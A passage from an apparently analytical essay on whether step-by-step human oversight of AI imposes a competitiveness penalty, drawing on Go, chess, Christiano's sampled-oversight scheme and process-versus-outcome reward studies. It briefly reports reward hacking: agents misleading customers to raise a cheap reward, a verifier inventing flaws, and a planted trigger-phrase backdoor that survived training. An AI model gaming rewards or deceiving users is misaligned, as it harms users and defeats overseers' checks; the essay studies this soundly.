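Gwern's pattern does appear in one part of the game. Silver and colleagues tracked corner sequences, the standard openings for the corners of the board. After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero tended to play a weak corner move. By 47 hours it most often played a sequence common among professionals, and it later switched to a previously unknown variation. It also learned some skills in a different order than people do. Beginners learn early to read ladders, in which one player chases another's stones across the board, but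 AlphaGo Zero learned to do so only much later in training.

All this counts more against training AI to copy people than against having people judge its steps. Christiano's self-driving car, which inherits the reaction time of the driver it imitates, has the same weakness as the human-trained network. An overseer who rates proposals isn't limited like this, because she may recognise a good move she would never have found. Move 37 is harder for her to judge, since experts saw it and still weren't sure it was good.

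### Human text as human knowledge

In 2025, Sutton told Patel that language models are partly a way of putting in human knowledge, which suggests that absorbing human reasoning from text gives them only a temporary advantage. He said that adding more knowledge improves a model, "so it feels good", but that this works only "up to the limits of the Internet". If systems that learn from their own experience overtake language models, as he expects, nothing in particular will make the leading systems reason like people, and requiring human-like steps for oversight will become a handicap again.

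Sutton also objected that language models learn to predict what a person would say, while an agent needs to predict what will happen and then learn from being wrong. Patel replied that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and developers can then train it on results. He cited language models' gold-medal-level performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because finding a proof is like standard planning and has a clear goal, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of actions. If he is right, the negative alignment tax that OpenAI reported in mathematics is a poor guide to the tax elsewhere.

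AlphaGo Master, which Silver and colleagues also tested, is the closest equivalent in Go to Patel's proposal. It used the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online, so a human starting point didn't stop it from becoming superhuman. AlphaGo Zero then beat it 89–11, which supports Sutton's view that starting from human knowledge is a mistake in practice.

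The size of the gap is less favourable to him. Master's rating was 4,858, which is 327 points below AlphaGo Zero but 1,119 above the version that beat Lee Sedol. Most of the improvement from that version to AlphaGo Zero therefore didn't require giving up human data. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the human games from that of the hand-designed features. In addition, a language model relies on human data far more broadly than a Go program does.

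### Stockfish and Leela

In chess, a program with more built-in structure overtook one with less. Leela started with only the rules and learned by playing at enormous scale until it was the best in the world. Stockfish used a search procedure designed by people and a human-written formula for judging positions. The formula was its weakness, according to the blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* Stockfish's developers borrowed Leela's approach and trained a neural network to judge positions, using one hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest. With this network added to its existing search, Stockfish soon overtook Leela. The post says Stockfish has been the top program since 2020, and it can run on a phone. The post is a second-hand account without match results, but the crossover it describes is the opposite of the one Sutton predicts.

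The post also describes hints of the same pattern on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. In 2025 the company Sapient reported a score of 40.3% for a model with 27 million parameters trained only for those puzzles, ahead of some much larger general models. Larger general-purpose models passed that score later that year, but they may have needed vastly more computation, so Sapient's approach could still be more efficient at its own level of performance.

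Stockfish is good evidence that a division of labour designed by people can remain competitive and even save computation. It is weaker evidence for human-structured decomposition, because the developers kept the search, which Sutton counts among the methods that scale, and replaced the part that contained human judgment about chess. A person also cannot check the result step by step, because the search examines billions of positions.

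Building the structure also takes human work that a compute multiplier leaves out. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) points out that conventional chess programs are highly tuned to their domain and take significant effort to adapt to other problems. Stockfish's developers could spend years refining one search procedure for one game, but a company that wanted a similar structure for drug design and contract law would have to design a different one for each.

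## The case that the penalty stays fixed or shrinks

A company that had to design its own equivalent of Stockfish for every industry would pay for human structure each time. People who expect the penalty to stay fixed or shrink think developers can avoid most of this cost. Christiano argues that developers need expensive oversight only to produce training data, so the finished system can run as cheaply as an unrestricted one. Others argue that language models learn from their training text how humans divide up tasks, so nobody has to build the structure by hand.

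### Oversight only during training

Christiano's argument is about an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer rates only a small share of the agent's decisions, and the agent predicts her ratings for the rest. Arbital's page on the idea, *Human in counterfactual loop*, suggests that for an AI that understands people very well, the predicted overseer may be better than the real one, who has less time to think. The agent can still go wrong by predicting the overseer's ratings badly.

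In Christiano's example, the agent makes a decision in a minute. The overseer then spends several hours evaluating it and asks hundreds of questions of AI assistants as capable as the agent. Doing this before every decision would be impractical, but in ordinary use the agent acts without waiting for an evaluation.

Christiano also gives a condition under which the agent loses nothing by being trained this way. Let V be how good an action is by human values, and A the score the overseer gives it. If the agent's best estimate of A equals its best estimate of V for every action, whatever evidence the agent has, then an agent that maximises A chooses the same actions as one that maximises V. The overseer's score has to reflect every relevant consideration that the agent could discover, but she doesn't have to know everything. Christiano finds this plausible, though not obvious, because the overseer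 has much more time than the agent and her assistants improve whenever the agent does.

He adds that even a very inefficient aligned system would be useful. If researchers could build one that was 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart, they could use it as the overseer to train an aligned system without that tenfold inefficiency.

### Consulting the overseer in one trial out of a hundred

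The developer still has to pay for the training data, and Christiano suggests reducing this cost by sampling. Let R be a cheap reward, such as how much money the agent earned. The agent receives R in every trial. In a random fraction e of trials the overseer also works out A, and the agent receives an additional (A − R)/e. Its average reward is then

R + e × (A − R)/e = A.

So on average the agent trains on the overseer's judgement, even though she rarely gives it. Suppose R = 0.8, A = 0.7 and e = 1%. In 99 trials out of 100, the agent receives 0.8. In the other, it receives 0.8 − 0.1/0.01 = −9.2. The average is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 9.2 = 0.7, which equals A.

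The drawback is that the reward becomes noisy. The correction equals (A − R)/e with probability e and zero otherwise, so it adds a variance of

e × ((A − R)/e)² − (A − R)² = (A − R)²(1 − e)/e.

In the example this is 0.99, so the standard deviation is about 1, which is larger than the reward itself. Noise slows learning, so the developer needs either a small gap between A and R or a larger e.

Suppose one consultation costs as much as 100 ordinary trials. With e = 1%, the average cost per trial is 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2, so training costs twice as much, before counting any extra trials needed to average out the noise. If the developer keeps e at 1% as training runs get longer, the penalty stays a factor of 2. It becomes an additive overhead only if the number of consultations stays fixed. For example, 10,000 consultations cost as much as a million trials, which doubles the cost of a million-trial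 run but adds only 1% to the cost of a 100-million-trial run.

Christiano gives a reason to expect a penalty closer to a fixed number. The agent can learn about the task itself from data that is easy to collect, so it needs the feedback that is harder to collect only to learn what people want beyond that. He also suggests replacing R with a trained prediction of A, based on R and any other available information. How hard this prediction is to learn depends on the complexity of the overseer's judgements, not the difficulty of the task. He would set e roughly equal to the prediction's typical error. With an error of 0.01 and e = 1%, the added variance is about 0.01, a hundredth of what it was with the crude reward.

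### When a stronger model exploits the cheap reward

The scheme is cheap only while the gap between A and R stays small. A weak agent rewarded for earning money may do so mostly through useful work. A stronger one may discover that misleading customers earns more, and then R rises while A falls. The developer can hold the noise at its original level only by consulting the overseer more often. These figures again assume that a consultation costs 100 trials:

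| Gap between A and R | Share of trials with a consultation | Training cost, compared with using R alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 8% | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 20% | 21 times |

The multiplier, which looked like a constant 2, now grows with the model's ability to exploit R. It can't exceed 101, its value when the overseer is consulted in every trial, but that limit assumes her consultations don't require more resources as the agent's decisions get harder to judge.

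The evidence on whether the gap widens is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites research in which more capable agents often scored higher than weaker ones on a badly specified reward but lower on the true one. It also cites an experiment on learned reward models in which the size of the model being trained made little difference, and another in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised its reward less than one with 1 billion. A trained prediction of A may keep the gap small for longer, although a capable agent could look for mistakes in the prediction too. Christiano thinks a strong agent needs very little feedback just to learn what the overseer wants, and that the developer could consult her even less often if there were no need to guard against adversarial errors.

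### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano has also pointed to a working system that resembles iterated amplification. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in October 2017, explains that AlphaGo Zero learns two functions. One predicts which move the program will choose, and the other predicts who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by both. It then trains the first function to predict the result of that search, so that the function learns to propose good moves directly. Better proposals make the next search stronger, which gives the function a better target to learn from.

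In amplification, a person working with copies of the model plays the role that tree search plays in AlphaGo Zero. If the analogy holds, this combination improves along with the model, so the overseer doesn't fall behind. The method also has no obvious ceiling at human ability, since AlphaGo Zero far surpassed human players.

Unlike most tasks, however, Go always gives the program a true signal about its moves, because somebody wins every simulated game, even when both sides play badly. Breaking a question into subquestions provides no such signal, and Christiano agreed in the comments that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification in general. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that people usually judge a Go program on ability alone, without separating it from alignment. The analogy therefore supports the claim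 that this kind of training can produce a very capable system, but not the claim that the system will keep doing what people want. Christiano accepts that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment, but he hopes that letting a well-intentioned system think for longer would.

One commenter doubted that the distillation step could be both safe and competitive. To make it safe, a developer has to restrict the models and training methods, while a rival can run the same loop without those restrictions. The commenter gave a 5% chance that an aligned system built this way would take at most twice as long to develop as an unrestricted one, a 30% chance of at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance of at most a hundred times as long. These are guesses, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way.

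### Structure learned from human text

One round of pretraining on text teaches a language model how to structure tasks in many fields, so developers no longer have to do it themselves. For example, a model trained on thousands of scientific reviews can propose a checklist for reviewing iron studies, apply it to each paper and explain why a study fails. It can do the same for contract law. The overseen and unrestricted systems can start from the same pretrained model, so pretraining adds nothing to the penalty. A better model should also propose more sensible steps and carry out each one more accurately.

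If the model's best solutions already consist mostly of steps a person would recognise, oversight rules out very little. In the earlier hypothetical example, the multiplier falls from 1.45 to 1.09 if the share of steps people can't judge falls from 5% to 1%. This argument depends on models continuing to reason in a human-like way when developers train them on outcomes.

Sutton expects the benefit of human text to be temporary. Trask replies in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, and that Sutton is in effect suggesting we rerun evolution from scratch. But saving computation early on doesn't show that human knowledge remains useful once a model has learned most of what people wrote.

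*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026), a post for the blog track of the ICLR machine learning conference, gives a reason the penalty might stay fixed or shrink. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge that researchers build into their systems, so its argument doesn't cover the knowledge in the training data. In chess and Go, a program can generate as many games as it needs, concentrate on useful positions, and rely on the results being correct. But people have to write text, and its quality depends on what they had reason to write. Text generated by a model still depends on people, because the model learned from them. According to Rogers's slides, such text can teach a model the form of a summary but can't supply new facts for it. She concludes that reliance on people is unavoidable wherever human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn.

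Rogers doesn't discuss oversight or decomposition, but if she is right, systems that learn only from their own experience may never overtake language models in fields such as law, where much of the subject is what people have written and decided. Her argument is weaker for mathematics and engineering, where a proof checker or an experiment can supply new information, and she exempts systems that model only physics or abstract logic. Her argument also concerns the information a model has more than how the model uses it. A model could get all its facts about case law from people and still combine them in a way no lawyer could follow.

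She notes that some researchers interpret the bitter lesson as still leaving people to define the problems and evaluate the solutions. On this reading, the lesson is only about where capability comes from, so a developer can let search and learning find the steps and still have people assess them.

### Tasks with no measurable outcome

Ought's case for process-based systems begins with work that people trust before they see any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists trust their age estimates for the first stone tools because they can date the surrounding sediment from traces of the earth's magnetic field. Ought wants AI to be useful in the same way for long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research.

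One of its examples is an adviser for business decisions. The outcome-based version learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires. The process-based version learns to suggest actions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools for evaluating them. Which version works better could depend on the type of decision. Trades produce thousands of clear results a day, so the outcome-based adviser would probably be better at trading. A hire may take years to prove good or bad, and the result depends on much besides the decision, so careful judgement in advance may work better. The penalty would then be positive for trading and negative for hiring.

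A penalty averaged over all tasks hides this difference. The penalty can also change sign on a single task if somebody finds a quick and reliable way to measure the outcome. A large negative penalty is unlikely to last, because a developer without oversight can copy the useful decomposition and tune it wherever results are available. Copying it would still help oversight, since the developer would be using a system whose steps people can mostly judge.

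Ought currently treats usefulness on such tasks as a separate benefit from safety, which comes from not giving the system an outcome measure to game. It expects the two benefits to merge once AI systems make most decisions. Without good process-based systems, people would either be unable to use AI for most of the work they care about or have highly effective systems pursuing flawed objectives.

Ought also argues that both outcome-based and process-based approaches can reinforce themselves. Tuning components to an overall score is hard to undo. In 2022 Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and tended to favour outcomes even where this worked worse. A process-based system, in turn, rules out changes that would blur its components' roles. Impressive results could also attract more researchers to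 the process-based approach, and laws on algorithmic transparency might strengthen it.

In 2022 Ought thought process-based systems were ahead, because most software used little machine learning and kept it to small, separate jobs. But it described the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Nobody knew how to make structured systems for vision and language competitive on standard benchmarks. Ought left open which approach would win. It thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based when AI became transformative, even with small amounts of outcome-based tuning.

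A commenter asked why the maintainers of a process-based system would preserve its components' roles despite strong pressure to tune it for results. The commenter thought modular systems might instead be preferred because they cost less. To build a robotic arm, a company could train one network to turn camera images into motor commands, or connect a general vision network to a general action network. The second option is likely to be much cheaper because many products share the cost of training the general networks. This is a better economic argument than Ought's, but it favours reusable components, and a person may not be able to judge what happens inside them. Another commenter doubted that process-based systems stay easier to check as they become more complex, and suggested that people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome.

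### Negative alignment taxes

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post written soon after OpenAI released o1, argues that some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, although some trade-offs between performance and alignment remain. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. RLHF makes models less toxic and much more useful, and the leading companies adopted it because they needed it to compete. The post also cites o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a reasoning trace improves both capability and safety, but this relies on the post's interpretation of how OpenAI trained the model.

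In the comments, one reader objected that raters usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. A company could ask them to reward only helpfulness, probably without losing any capability. The right baseline for measuring the competitiveness penalty is therefore that company's model, not the raw model before RLHF. Another reader pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while a safe transformative system remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

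Two early papers from Anthropic found that the tax shrank or disappeared in larger models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Instead of RLHF, it used a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On Python programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt made models slightly worse, with no clear trend by size. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might impose a larger tax.

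Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, averaged their models' accuracy over seven language tests. When the questions came without worked examples, RLHF hurt the small models but helped those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. When the questions included worked examples, the large models did about as well as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues cautioned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described the cost of alignment training as modest relative to pretraining.

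This is weak evidence about decomposition. None of these methods required a model to work in steps that people could judge. RLHF rewards whole answers, so it is closer to outcome supervision. The tests used short questions, so we can infer little from them about a project with hundreds of steps. The comparison was also with the raw model, and Bai and colleagues attributed the programming improvement to better instruction following, which a developer could get by training for helpfulness alone.

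### Later measurements

Larger models can still perform much worse after safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a thousand examples to train s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. One dataset had long reasoning before each refusal, and another had a short, fixed line of thought and an immediate refusal.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
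|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After training on immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on immediate refusals erased everything the model had gained from reasoning training. The amount of capability lost to safety training also depended on how well the data suited the model. The long-reasoning examples came from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. They lowered another model from that family by only about one percentage point on a test of graduate-level science questions, but they also did less to make it safe. All the models in the experiment were the same size and shared a base model, so the results can't show a trend with scale, though they do show that the loss doesn't disappear once models pass 13 billion parameters.

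Researchers have since reduced the tax, for example by introducing safety data earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) mixed synthetic alignment data into pretraining and found only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing remedies reduce the loss, though a slight one remains. The choice of baseline is a problem here too. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training. By that definition, a method that causes no drop has no tax, even if a rival could have used the same training time to improve its model.

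Model size may also matter less than the choice of method. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within three families. Performance rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. How developers aligned a model affected its balance of safety and usefulness more than its size did.

Canale comes closest to measuring the trend directly. Canale writes the effort needed to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target as aN^α. If α is 0, the effort is the same at every model size. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model and becomes a smaller share of a budget proportional to N. Reanalysing data on small text classifiers, Canale found that the computation needed to make them resist attacks grew as N^0.60. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

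Canale then trained small corrective add-ons for Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated dispositions such as seeking power. The result for false answers became much weaker when the target depended on each model's starting error. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to classify. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. Training removed it quickly when the defender knew the trigger, but otherwise it survived at four of the five sizes tested.

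These are preliminary results from a single author, who makes no claim about frontier models and didn't test decomposition. They favour a shrinking penalty for some kinds of correction, but the local exponents rose towards 1 in the larger Qwen models. Canale proves that local exponents rise when the total effort is a sum of parts that grow at different rates, because the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. In an invented example where the effort is N^0.5 + 0.001 × N^1.2, it takes 10% of the budget at N = 100, 1.7% at a million and 6.3% at a billion, so a researcher who stopped at a million would report that the penalty shrinks with scale.

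## Whether step-by-step supervision loses to outcome rewards

Canale measured the penalty for correcting a model after pretraining. The most direct evidence on the penalty for supervising individual steps comes from mathematics, where a program can check many final answers with almost no compute. Mathematics is therefore a hard test for step-by-step supervision, because outcome rewards work about as well there as they do anywhere.

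### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one mistaken step.

Their most process-based method trained the model to imitate complete human-written solutions. Their most outcome-based method showed the model five worked examples, let it write its own solutions, and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. The outcome-based method needed one to four tokens of human-supplied labels per question, while imitation needed hundreds. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

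| Training | How the solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Correct final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
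| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitation led by only one or two percentage points on final answers, but trace error was much higher when the model learned from correct answers alone. The trace figures are noisy because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% trace error would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on a mistake, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

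The fifth row is surprising because that model never learned from human judgements of its steps, yet its trace error was close to that of the process-based methods. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They also warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields a bad step can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting greater satisfaction.

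### Competition problems in 2023

Lightman and colleagues based their claim of a negative alignment tax on a comparison of reward models alone, which is narrower than the phrase suggests. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and never trained it with reinforcement learning. They scored each reward model by how often its top-ranked solution had the right answer. Their best process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over outcome supervision and notes that the labels took a lot of human work. On 234 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%.

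In a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on the same solutions and changed only the supervision, which came from the large process reward model instead of human labellers. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data they tried, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. In their results, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. They think this explains the disagreement with Uesato and colleagues, whose process reward model was trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions.

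The advantage of step labels also grew with one kind of scale, the computation used for search. The process reward model's lead widened as the reward models chose from more candidate solutions, up to 1,860 per problem. A likely reason is that a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing, and a model that checks steps is better at rejecting them.

However, the outcome-supervised competitor in this experiment was a judge choosing among a fixed model's outputs, which was not the best that outcome supervision could do. The labellers also knew each problem's final answer, and the annotators in the 2022 experiment had a full reference solution. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) classifies process supervision partly by whether the correct answer is available. Neither experiment shows how well people judge steps when nobody knows the answer, which is when researchers most want step-by-step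 oversight.

### Outcome rewards at scale

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested the competing method that Lightman and colleagues had left out. They trained a model called R1-Zero from a pretrained model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, using only reinforcement learning. Programs checked whether its final answers were correct or its code passed tests, and whether it had put its reasoning in the right place. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning said. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

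Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote over several solutions, it reached 86.7%. The model learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although the researchers hadn't trained it on examples of doing any of this.

Guo and colleagues chose this design because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover, which is essentially Sutton's argument. Their later models give that argument weak support. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so they trained a new version on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. That version scored 59.0% on AIME, which they attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language, raised the score to 74.0%,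 and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. But on a Chinese olympiad, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. The two models' training differed in many ways besides the effort to make R1 readable, so these figures don't isolate the effect of that effort.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek also tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A grade-school solution has one step per line, but reasoning that explores an idea, questions it and returns to an earlier one is harder to divide. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. If a model does the judging, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the developer has to keep retraining the judge.

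The last objection applies to learned judges in general, and Guo and colleagues also chose not to use learned outcome reward models for reasoning. They used a learned reward for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because using it for longer led to reward hacking. Outcome supervision had the advantage in mathematics and code because a simple program could check the result but not the reasoning steps. Guo and colleagues concede that scaling up their method remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no reliable reward exists.

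DeepSeek's failed attempt doesn't show whether the penalty grows or shrinks with scale, because that would require the same comparison at two or more scales. DeepSeek explained why it stopped but didn't report such a comparison. It could have had the same experience if process supervision always needed three times the computation, if that multiplier were growing, or if the tools of the time were poor and would soon improve.

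R1 did change the baseline, though, because a process-supervised system now has to compete with large-scale reinforcement learning on outcomes. The 2023 result did not test that comparison. Liu and colleagues report that most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on outcome rewards, so most developers seem to have made the same choice as DeepSeek. This suggests that human-judged steps carry a competitiveness penalty on problems with checkable answers, at least once the cost of the labels is included.

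### When outcomes are enough in theory

The proof in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcomes are nearly as informative as steps works by converting one kind of data into the other. Suppose a learner has many solutions, each with only a total score. It looks for a rule for scoring single steps whose scores add up as closely as possible to the totals. It then trains as if that rule were real step feedback. For solutions of H steps, the error in the estimated value of a policy, meaning a way of choosing steps, is at most proportional to

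H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of scored solutions, K is the number of scoring rules under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage, as the largest factor by which the new policy takes some step in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data.

To hold this bound constant, n has to grow in proportion to C × H³. If C doesn't change, a solution with ten times as many steps could need a thousand times as much data. But this is only an upper limit, and learning from step feedback also gets harder with length, so the real gap may be much smaller.

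The result depends mostly on C. Suppose a solution consists of 20 independent choices, and the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each one. The ratio between the policies is then 2 for any single choice and 2^20, or about a million, for the whole solution. The proof shows that a small single-choice ratio is enough for outcome learning, which researchers had thought depended on the whole-solution ratio.

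The ratio stays at 2 only if the description of the situation at each step leaves out the earlier choices. In a language model, the natural description is all the text so far. By the twentieth choice that text contains the other nineteen, so the ratio for a single step is also about a million, and the theorem still holds but gives a much weaker guarantee.

### When the signal fades

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for long chains in which coverage gets exponentially worse with length. The final result is right only if every step is right, and the learner sees only whether that result passed. Good and bad steps often lead to similar intermediate states, so the evidence about a step shrinks by a factor η < 1 with each later step.

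Emadi's example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, from which a factory tests 10,000 finished wafers. The initial signal strength, Δ², is 0.2. If η is 0.85, the final tests are informative about only the last 47 stages or so, and the factory needs at least one check along the way. If η is 0.90, the tests reach back 72 stages and are enough on their own. These figures fit the formula

critical horizon = ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η).

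More data extends the horizon very slowly. Doubling it from 47 stages to 94 would take 20 million wafers instead of 10,000. A developer who runs a model many times from the same starting point faces a similar limit. If the results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of runs is worth at most ten independent ones.

| | *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| How steps determine the result | Step scores add up to the total | Every step has to be right |
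| How well the data cover new behaviour | Coverage stays bounded as tasks get longer | Coverage worsens exponentially |
| What the learner has to find out | How good a policy is overall | Whether a particular early step was good |
| Cost of having only outcomes | Polynomial in length | Exponential beyond the critical horizon |

A learner can estimate a policy's overall value accurately while wrongly assigning credit to individual steps, if its errors cancel in the total. An accurate total is enough to build a competitive system, but an overseer can't use it to find where the reasoning went wrong.

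If Emadi's assumptions hold for AI systems, the penalty for step supervision should shrink as tasks get longer, because outcome training becomes less effective. Step supervision would also need more checks, almost in proportion to the number of steps. R1-Zero succeeded with solutions thousands of tokens long, so the outcome signal doesn't always fade quickly. But tokens aren't the same as steps, and the pretrained model could already solve some of the problems. Emadi's model also assumes that the data come from a fixed policy, while reinforcement learning keeps improving the policy and collecting new data from it.

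A developer can also evaluate an intermediate step by restarting the model from that step repeatedly and counting how often it goes on to succeed. So even if long tasks require feedback on steps, that feedback doesn't have to come from human judgement.

### Judging proofs

In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning, this time for proofs, which have no final number to check. Models trained on final answers still produced invalid proofs and labelled them correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. They then used the verifier to reward a proof-writing model during training.

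The verifier could also earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and trained another model to check them. Adding this model's feedback to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the same checking model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of the scores. The proof-writing model also earned about a quarter of its reward for assessing its own proof honestly.

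As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the checking model confirm any flaws the verifier reported. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed criticisms supported that score, and full marks if the models found no real flaw. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

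The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 criticisms of each, 4,096 criticisms in all, and then went through up to 16 rounds of revision.

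This is only a partial return to step supervision. The verifier evaluates the reasoning and was first trained to imitate human experts, but it scores whole proofs. The contest results can't be converted into a compute multiplier because no program could have supplied outcome rewards for these proofs. The results fit Ought's expectation that judging the process works better where nobody can measure the outcome.

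### Step scores from outcome training

Other researchers have obtained step judgements without human labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a model to read a solution, write out its thoughts, mark each step as valid or invalid, and then say whether the final answer was right. They rewarded only its judgement of the final answer, but its marking of the steps also improved. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, but it was built on an older model, so the comparison doesn't show that human labels are worse.

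Fan and colleagues also explain when this should work. They show that

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to the judge's errors − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known.

The left side of the inequality is how much the judge's written thoughts reveal about which steps are valid. Suppose the outcome starts out as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. The last term subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known. In mathematics the labels nearly settle the outcome, so this term might be 0.1, and the thoughts must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. For an agent whose success depends on much besides its own steps, the term might be 0.6, which would make the bound negative and guarantee nothing. This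 fits the paper's measurements on tasks for AI agents, where the same training raised the model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench with only a prompt, so the ability to judge steps may come largely with general reasoning ability. If so, the penalty would be more likely to shrink as systems scale, because stronger models would also judge steps better.

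### A limited role for step scores

On hard problems, outcome training can fail to teach the model anything, because when every attempt fails, no attempt scores better than the average. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 16 attempts in a row about 85% of the time. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that one 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 79.2% of a set of hard problems, and still did on 77.5% after a full pass of outcome training.

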